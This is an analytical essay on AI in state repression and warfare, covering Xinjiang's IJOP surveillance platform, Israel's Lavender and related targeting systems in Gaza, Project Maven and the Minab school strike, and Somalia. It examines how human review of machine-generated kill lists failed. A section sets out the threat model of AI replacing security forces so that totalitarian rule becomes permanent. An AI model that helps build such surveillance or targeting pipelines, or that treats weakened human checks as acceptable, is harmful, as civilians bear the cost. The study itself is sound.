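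The government also had older ways of finding people to detain. In December 2014 local authorities began handing out a list of 75 signs of religious extremism, such as a big beard on a young man or suddenly giving up alcohol. Starting that year, the region also sent 200,000 officials to visit families and report on them. Soviet police used card files and denunciations to fill regional arrest quotas in 1937 and 1938. Xinjiang would therefore probably have seen mass detention without the platform, possibly on a similar scale.

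The IJOP probably changed which people the police detained. A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture includes a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T. The IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because a foreign number, which belonged to her sister, had called her four times in March 2017. A village informer would have struggled to discover those calls, and the list gives their length in seconds. But the list also records that another detainee had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, which must have come from someone's memory or an old file. About a tenth of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, and none alleges that the detainee committed or plotted violence.

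The surveillance system also extended control beyond the camps. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after police released him from a detention centre. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and an officer advised him to stay at home. Screening people by hand across a whole region would take an enormous number of guards with up-to-date lists.

The same official's account complicates the usual worry about automation bias. In June 2017, officials detained nearly every flagged person they could reach. Later, when they had more alerts than they could handle, they asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and recorded that all was well. They checked very little in either period, which at first put people in the camps and later kept some out. More accurate software would not have helped people whom the government wanted to detain for lawful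 behaviour.

### Does surveillance reduce protest?

The best statistical evidence comes from other parts of China and concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched local governments' purchases of the technology with records of unrest, and found that governments bought more after local unrest. The paper then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest by using the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition for their police than in places that had bought less.

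This is better evidence than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras, because police can't control the weather. The purchasing pattern also fits the causal claim, since officials bought more after facing unrest. But the study measures protests, not arrests, and a city can have fewer protests because people have grown afraid or because the police arrive sooner. Surveillance also has limits. In November 2022, a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, set off protests against Covid lockdowns in many Chinese cities. Police traced some of the protesters through their phones, but the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks.

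### Exports and newer models

The platform has spread within China. CETC won a contract worth about $43 million to build an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, according to a January 2020 procurement document found by Human Rights Watch. Ningxia has the country's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. It is unclear how police there use the system.

Evidence from outside China is mostly about cameras and facial recognition. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Here too, a threat to the government coincides with weak constraints on its power. The paper did not find the same pattern in AI imports from the United States. Cameras alone would not reproduce Xinjiang's system, which also needed checkpoints,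 compulsory identity cards and a vast staff of officials to enter the data.

Language models could replace part of that staff. The IJOP was weakened by exhausted officers who filled in forms without asking real questions. A model can read messages, transcribe calls and write a file on every person flagged, at a cost that falls each year. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a ChatGPT user with apparent links to a Chinese government body had asked for help with a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn police about travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The request is not evidence that anyone built the tool, but the plan is close to what the IJOP already did.

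Iran shows that a government can watch its people closely and still resort to gunfire. UN investigators reported in 2025 that the authorities were using drones, facial recognition and a phone app called Nazer to enforce the compulsory hijab. This did not prevent the nationwide protests that began that December. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the government cut off the internet and telephones on 8 January, and security forces fired on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns. A human rights organisation that the mission considers credible estimated more than 7,000 deaths and, by mid-February, more than 50,000 arrests. The government put the deaths at 3,117. Facial recognition may have helped police find people afterwards, but the killing required soldiers and police willing to shoot.

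### Could AI make such rule permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), asked why totalitarian regimes had not lasted. One of his answers was that after Stalin and Mao died, their successors were less committed to total control. Another was that people could see that freer countries were richer. Caplan feared that new technology and a single world government could remove these weaknesses.

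*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, takes the argument further. If AI systems could do all the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a ruler could give them a fixed set of goals, store exact copies and regularly check that the systems still followed those goals. The regime would then survive its founder's death and no longer need obedient people. The paper argues that it could last for millions of years if no outside power could overthrow it and the AI reliably pursued the goals it was given.

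Xinjiang is weak evidence that AI can replace the people who carry out repression, because its system depended on hundreds of thousands of them. One of them told Human Rights Watch that "everyone wants to leave". If AI takes over their work, repression no longer depends on people's cooperation, which has been one of its oldest limits. This is the most worrying part of the argument. But dictators have usually had more to fear from insiders than from popular uprisings. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A ruler can use AI to watch the generals, but is then vulnerable to whoever runs the AI.

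Another difficulty for a permanent totalitarian government is getting accurate information. Officials in Xinjiang filled the platform with false reports that all was well, and a government that punishes bad news will receive more such reports. Sensors help because they don't rely on officials' reports, but they are better at recording where people go than at showing what people would do if they saw a chance to rebel. Rival states would also have to disappear or stay out of the way indefinitely. Martin's judgement that a permanent worldwide totalitarian order is implausible therefore seems right for anything like present technology, though it is less secure if machines can replace the security forces entirely. A much more likely danger is that AI keeps a repressive government in power for a few extra decades, which is long enough to do great harm, since the camps in Xinjiang did most of their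 known harm in about three years.

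## AI-generated target lists in Gaza

Israel's army also used software to pick individuals out of a closely watched population, but in Gaza it targeted them with air strikes instead of sending them to camps. Much of what outsiders know comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the systems during the war spoke to the reporters anonymously, and the army disputes much of what they said. The death toll in Gaza is in the tens of thousands, far below a million, and nobody outside the army can say how many of those deaths resulted from strikes on targets the software suggested. The case is useful mainly as evidence of how human review can fail.

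### What changed after 7 October

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted 240. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, because such a strike often kills the whole family. An officer first had to confirm that the man was a senior member of Hamas, find his address and learn when he was home. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After the October attack, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes, regardless of rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

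Commanders also wanted targets faster than intelligence staff could supply them. "They really shouted at us," said a senior officer whom +972 calls B. On days when the list ran short, he said, the army attacked people the software had rated less likely to be militants.

The army loosened its rules on civilian deaths at the same time. One officer said it would accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another put the limit at 15. It had previously accepted none for low-ranking militants. B. remembered a limit of 15 that dropped to five after the first week and then rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some battalion and brigade commanders. By comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike with 15 civilian deaths.

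The actual toll could be much lower than these limits. On 17 October 2023 the air force bombed the Bureij refugee camp to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. One officer said the army had authorised about 300 civilian deaths for the strike. *Civilian Casualties*, an archive kept by the monitoring group Airwars, records at least 92 civilians killed, 40 of them children.

### How the systems worked

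The officers described three systems. All were, at least formally, decision-support systems, because a person approved each strike. The table follows +972's account except in two places. The Gospel's colour-coded estimates come from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, and the description of its human check comes from the army's statement of its rules.

| System | What it took in | What it produced | Where people entered |
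|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely each person was to be a militant | Chose the training data and the cut-off score, then briefly checked each target |
| The Gospel | Intelligence on buildings | Buildings to bomb, with colour-coded estimates of civilian harm | Analysts were supposed to verify each target |
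| Where's Daddy? | Names of marked people and data on their movements | An alert when a person came home | Officers added names and marked the house for bombing |

Lavender was trained on data about known militants and then used to identify people who resembled them. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious signs were sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data also included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them would make the system more likely to mark other people whose phone habits resembled those of civil servants.

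The number of people on the list depended partly on the cut-off score officers chose and how broadly they defined a Hamas operative. The list held about 37,000 people at its peak, but B. said the number "changed all the time" as officers moved the cut-off. When they used a broad definition, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked by hand and found that 90% had ties to Hamas. From then on, the officers said, the army asked them to treat a mark almost as an order and did not require them to look at the intelligence behind it. They only had to confirm that the target was a man, because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. B., who said he "had zero added value as a human," spent about 20 seconds on each target, often listening to a voice, and checked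 dozens a day.

### The army's denial

The Guardian published the army's full reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the civilian harm expected from each strike. It blamed Hamas for fighting from homes, schools and hospitals, and rejected any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

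The Israeli army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that learns from lists of known militants and ranks other people by how closely they resemble them. He said the army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also insisted that people made the final decisions, which is harder to test because officers can ignore even a strict rule. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not seem to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the competing claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

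The 20-second review is also in dispute. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting by the *Washington Post* and think that early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. This is closer to B.'s account than it first appears, because he described a check so minimal that it took 20 seconds, under a standard his superiors had set, rather than a time limit.

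The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. If both are right, the bombing hardly overlapped with the automatic use of the list. Another officer remembered the permissive limits lasting for most of his service. The officers agree on the general picture, but it is unclear how long the worst period lasted.

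### 3,700 mistakes

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% of them were not militants, it wrongly marked 3,700 people. But the 10% is an estimate from a sample, and if staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 2,400 and 5,000. The error rate probably also rose whenever officers lowered the cut-off score, because the people they added looked less like known militants.

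To cut the share of people on the final list by mistake to 1%, reviewers would have had to find and remove about 3,360 of the 3,700 people wrongly listed, or 91%, without removing any real militants. An officer who reviewed 50 names a day would see about five mistaken ones, and would need the underlying intelligence to tell them from the other 45.

Checking for a man's voice could not do this. It would remove any women, but not a son, brother or other man to whom a militant had given his phone, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose that way.

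A better check would have taken longer but might have been feasible. At 20 seconds a name, checking all 37,000 people on the list takes about 206 hours of work, or a little over two hours for 100 officers. At half an hour a name, the same officers would need about 19 days of ten-hour shifts, and at a full shift a name, more than a year. The army probably could not have given 37,000 people the scrutiny it once gave a few dozen commanders, but it could have read some of the evidence on each person or worked from a shorter list.

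### How well people catch a machine's errors

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how readily people defer to AI. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Each saw a rapid series of images and had to remember whether one of them had carried an enemy or a civilian symbol. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, barely better than guessing. But they could not look at the images again, and the task was not meant to resemble real targeting.

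Future officers did much better on a task they could check. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to get the answer right, they switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 civilians of similar age and education. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% or so of trials and civilians in about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

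The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, and concludes that distrust of algorithms is far more common than automation bias. That conclusion seems overstated, because the count appears to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

In an earlier version of the aircraft test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, AI advice influenced people with moderate familiarity with AI more than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, estimated that the least familiar changed their answer after the AI's advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the moderately familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so the figures measure influence rather than error.

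The experiment closest to the Gaza case found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. According to a reader's summary of the results, posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

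This seriously challenges the common view that soldiers believe whatever a computer tells them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, nevertheless urges caution about a single study. The study compared trust in a machine with trust in people, which does not show whether a reviewer would notice a wrong name. The participants also had no commander demanding more targets and no instruction to treat the system's output as an order.

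That instruction probably mattered more than any bias the officers had. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator. War on the Rocks (2026) likewise argues that doctrine and command climate determine whether people exercise judgment or treat it as an obstacle. Career concerns can also encourage commanders to defer to AI. The Modern War Institute points out that a commander who trusts his own instinct and gets it wrong may look reckless, whereas one who followed the AI can say he used the best tool available.

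So a brief review can work if the reviewer can see the relevant evidence and is free to say no. According to the officers, the reviewers in Gaza did not have the evidence in front of them and had little reason to look for it.

### What the software did and what commanders chose

Lavender's mistakes probably caused the smaller part of the harm. If 100 strikes target men at home, the software has wrongly marked ten of the men, and each strike also kills one civilian bystander, then 110 civilians die. A perfect list would prevent ten strikes and save 20 of these civilians, but the other 90 would still die. The reported limits allowed 15 or 20 bystander deaths per strike.

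Commanders chose to attack junior men at home, usually at night, when their families were there. Officers said they used unguided bombs on these men to save more expensive ones. The army replied that such bombs are standard in developed militaries and that most of the munitions it used were guided. It also said that its aircraft calculate the release point precisely, but even a perfectly aimed bomb would have killed the family if it brought down the house.

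Other failures came from the software or the data behind it. The officers said one program miscounted the civilians in a house, and that bombs sometimes hit a home after the target had left, because nobody had checked in real time whether the target was still there. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

The army could not have pursued thousands of junior militants to their homes without a quick way to find them, and the software did little harm until someone decided to bomb the people it found. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to Where's Daddy? on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought such a serious decision should not have been his to make.

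B. trusted the statistical approach more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October. This is a fair point about who should identify targets, but it does not apply to the limits on civilian deaths, because people set those in the same weeks. Another officer thought the limits had "an element of revenge".

### Who died

Gaza's Health Ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the officers' description of strikes on homes, but the figures cannot be used to tell which of those strikes hit targets that Lavender had flagged.

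The best evidence on how many of the dead were militants is a leaked military intelligence database. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described it in 2025, in an investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*. The database names 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. The Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then, so if the database included every militant death, about 83% of the dead were civilians.

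The database probably misses some militants, because it excludes fighters whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. But studies suggest that the Health Ministry may also have missed tens of thousands of deaths. The army did not dispute the figures when reporters first asked about them. Three weeks later, it said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why.

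The army's own public claims still imply that most of the dead were civilians. In January 2025 its outgoing chief of staff said that Israel had killed 20,000 militants. If 20,000 of the 53,000 dead were militants, 62% were civilians. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Programme said a civilian share as high as 83% was very rare across a whole war. In the programme's data, which go back to 1989, civilians had made up a larger share of the dead only in Srebrenica, Rwanda and the Russian siege of Mariupol.

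The database could also be a better test of Lavender than the sample of a few hundred names, because its entries reportedly come from the militant groups' own documents. The army could check Lavender's list against the database name by name, but outsiders cannot because the reporters obtained only the totals.

### Would the bombing have happened anyway?

Israel would almost certainly still have bombed Gaza very heavily without these systems. It had strong reasons to attack after 7 October, and one of the officers described strikes on evacuated high-rises that were meant only to deter. About 38,000 of the 53,000 deaths came after the first six weeks, and by April 2024 officers said the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for strikes on homes.

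However, roughly 300 people a day died in the early weeks, compared with about 70 a day from then until May 2025. Many things changed over that time, including where people lived and how the army fought, so software cannot explain the whole difference. But it probably allowed the army to attack many more homes than its staff could have found by hand.

Shereshevsky thinks this increase in volume is a greater danger than automation bias. The laws of war permit an army to attack enemy fighters but do not require it to attack all of them, and armies have often attacked fewer simply because they could not find them all. He imagines human analysts who identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. Even if every target is lawful, the AI system could lead to far more destruction. He says it is still an open question whether armies in a war as bitter as this one would destroy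 much less without AI.

Gaza supports the claim that fear weakens restraint, but weak institutions alone do not explain what happened there. Israel has skilled engineers, military lawyers, independent courts and an elected parliament. Yet one officer said that the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for civilian deaths. Some members of parliament challenged the army's count of dead militants in 2024 and found it inflated. The officers said the mass strikes on junior militants ended because of American pressure and because most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed; they did not credit courts or parliament. One of them also said the army had wanted to save its bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

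## The Minab school strike and AI targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. That morning an American cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using AI to help choose targets on a larger scale than ever before, and critics soon blamed the software, while officials blamed people. American intelligence had kept a file on the Minab site for years, and the file was wrong, whereas in Gaza Israel's software picked out men whom the army had never tracked. The death toll is far below a million, but the strike is one of the best-documented cases in which everyone who was supposed to catch a mistake missed it.

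### From sensor data to a ranked list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone footage with computer vision. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it works. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Officers can then request a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by strategic importance. For each target, Maven suggests which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon. An officer approves the plan on the same screen. After the strike, Maven reviews the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the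 Pentagon's chief AI officer, said commanders had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this.

In late 2024, Palantir's system added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred from military work. It is unclear how much Claude contributed to the choice of targets in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps officers identify "points of interest". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because American officers helping Ukraine in 2022 used "points of interest" as a euphemism for potential targets. They did so to avoid seeming to fight Russia themselves, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review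 of Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, including 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air-defence sites. On the busiest day of the American effort in Ukraine, the unit using Maven passed along 267 targets. The White House called everything American forces hit in Iran a legitimate military target, but journalists found wrecked civilian buildings.

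These totals do not show how many targets Maven found. Hudson, a critic of the system, writes that it supported almost all the American strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to choosing the bomb. Many of the fixed sites were already on lists that analysts had compiled over decades.

### The school in Minab

The school building used to belong to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by the *Times* show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, and the building got three public entrances. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The rest of the block remained a military site, and Human Rights Watch (2026) places the school on the inner edge of the Guards' compound.

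An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the military's official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who chose targets. The Decoder, relaying an investigation by the *Los Angeles Times*, describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Other staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but none corrected the entry.

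The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, passed the building as a military target to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, which turned the entry into missile coordinates. The *Times* also found that the military had relied on images about seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, the images dated from around 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. They should have shown that something had changed, if anyone had compared them with older ones.

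Several people still had a chance to stop the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that military lawyers review Central Command's target list and that staff check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they see something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Commanders can also order "target vetting", which tests the intelligence behind a target, but need not. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command ordered it.

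The most damaging claim is that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* attributes the claim to CNN's sources, anonymous officials who may want to protect their own agencies. If they are right, the commanders knew that the records were unreliable and accepted the risk, which is worse than overlooking one analyst's note.

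The weapon was a Tomahawk, which only the United States uses in this war. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The number of missiles that hit the school is less certain. Middle East Eye quotes an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman who called it a "double-tap" strike, with a second missile following the first, and another Iranian official who also believed there were two. The *Times* found that the neighbouring base was hit again within about two hours. A second missile at the school itself would be harder to explain as part of one mistake, especially if survivors of the first had taken shelter there.

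Every count of the dead exceeds 150. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) reports that Iranian health officials counted more than 165 dead in early March, most of them under 12. Iranian officials later told reporters the toll was at least 175, while the foreign ministry spoke of 168 children. In September, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran gave a lower figure of more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News report. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives the mission's exact figure as 156, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives it as 157. The mission's figure is probably the safest to use, since Iran's government is a party to the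 war and its numbers vary.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. It cited the strike on the school, which it considered clearly identifiable as a school, and a strike in Lamerd, where missiles sprayed tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding also does not require that anyone meant to kill children. An officer could have deliberately aimed the missile at the school building while believing it was part of the base.

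### Human error or AI?

In March, officials told the *Times* that the mistake was probably an ordinary human error rather than the result of new technology. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab was a fixed site that people had put on a list long before the war. A similar mistake happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency, and the military assumed that the CIA had checked.

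Later accounts describe a larger role for the software. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had made the final decision.

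These accounts could all be true. People left a false entry in the database, Maven may have ingested it and ranked it highly, and an officer then approved it. If so, the software may have made a human error harder to see. A target near the top of a new list looks recently checked, even when its record is ten years old. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That is the pattern of automation bias that many people feared in Gaza, though nobody has shown that it happened with this target.

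Lack of time is a weak excuse. Spending a full hour on each of the 13,000 targets over 38 days would have taken about 340 hours of work a day, or 34 analysts on ten-hour shifts. The *Times* reports that the two main intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military's regional commands. Staff could also have checked the first day's fixed targets weeks before the war, since the United States chose when to start it.

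The strike would probably have happened without AI. The Guards' navy was a top priority, the base was in the database, and the military had bombed the wrong building before without AI. AI more plausibly affected how many similar mistakes occurred. If one entry in a thousand had gone out of date in the same way, an army that strikes 100 targets would probably never notice, but one that strikes 13,000 would hit about 13 civilian sites.

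### What the Pentagon has not released

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and put a general from outside Central Command in charge. The general sent the findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military leaders had also held off on a standard review, in which analysts go through all the intelligence on a strike. Military leaders almost always order this review soon after a strike this prominent.

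CNN's sources disagreed about the reason for the delay. One said the intelligence review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. A defence official said it took time to trace layers of mistakes going back years, which fits what reporters have found about the database. Another source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid embarrassment. After the June 2025 war, the Defense Intelligence Agency had produced a similar review that contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director was later fired.

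Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned from the people involved, even though other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and might have been using records just as old.

In March more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it (TechFinitive, *Is the military's use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*). In July lawmakers again demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The public still has no official answer to either question, and does not know who approved the target or whether anyone has searched the database for other converted buildings.

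### The checks that had gone

In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to prevent this kind of disaster, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. It was meant to map where civilians were in real time and study the risks to them before an attack, with support from a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, when Hegseth was making "lethality" the military's priority. Allam's sources, more than a dozen current and former national security staff, said the administration had also let lower-ranking officials authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people and places the military could attack.

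Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Someone whose job was to map civilians around a naval base would have had a good chance of noticing a playground. But the programme was still being put into practice when it ended, and the false entry had gone uncorrected throughout its three years. It is fair to say that the Pentagon removed the people most likely to find the mistake, but they might not have found it in time to save the school.

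The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) describes an inspector general's report, published in May, which found that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the measures it was required to take to reduce civilian harm. The inspector general also found that deep cuts had left the military unable to protect civilians adequately or track harm when it occurred. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes a second internal report. The civilian protection centre had lost most of its 40 staff and scrapped a database of records. It was developing an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

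Supervision of AI itself was just as limited. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office responsible for the safe use of military AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war began (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Three people can write guidance, but they can hardly test a system that produces hundreds of targets a day.

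Seven weeks before the strike, the Pentagon published an AI strategy that treated delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The database entry had already been wrong for a decade, so the strategy cannot explain it, and seven weeks left little time to change how a headquarters checks targets. The strategy and the cuts to civilian protection are better understood as results of the same preference for speed.

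The Pentagon has serious reasons for that preference. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI lets American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". A missile battery destroyed in the morning cannot fire at American troops that afternoon, and if strikes follow one another quickly enough, Iran has no time to repair what it has lost. Officials are also thinking about China. A military that expects to fight a rival with its own AI will want to practise at full speed, and Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that American officials privately told a British counterpart they were "not ready" for an invasion of Taiwan.

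Minab fits poorly with the claim that grave threats lead to catastrophe. Iran did not threaten the survival of the United States, which chose the day of the attack, and Allam's sources said the administration had inflated its threat assessments. The fear of China is more serious, but it concerns a war that has not happened. Minab better supports the other half of the claim, because the Pentagon had weakened its checks before the war and then made a mistake those checks were meant to prevent.

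### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

One strike cannot show whether AI makes war more dangerous for civilians in general. Airwars has tried to find out by looking at Somalia, where the United States has attacked the militant group al-Shabaab for years and where Maven arrived in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, published in November, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. The table compares figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) and includes deaths per strike calculated from them.

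| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

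Looser rules could explain both changes. Earlier in 2017 Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement that commanders be nearly certain a strike there would not hurt civilians. That would probably have led to more strikes and more deaths in each, even without new software. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

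Maven may also have done little in its first months. Manson reports that special forces in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, and it once spotted a man hiding in bushes whom every human viewer had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven cannot have caused many deaths while it was disconnected, so the looser rules better explain most of the rise.

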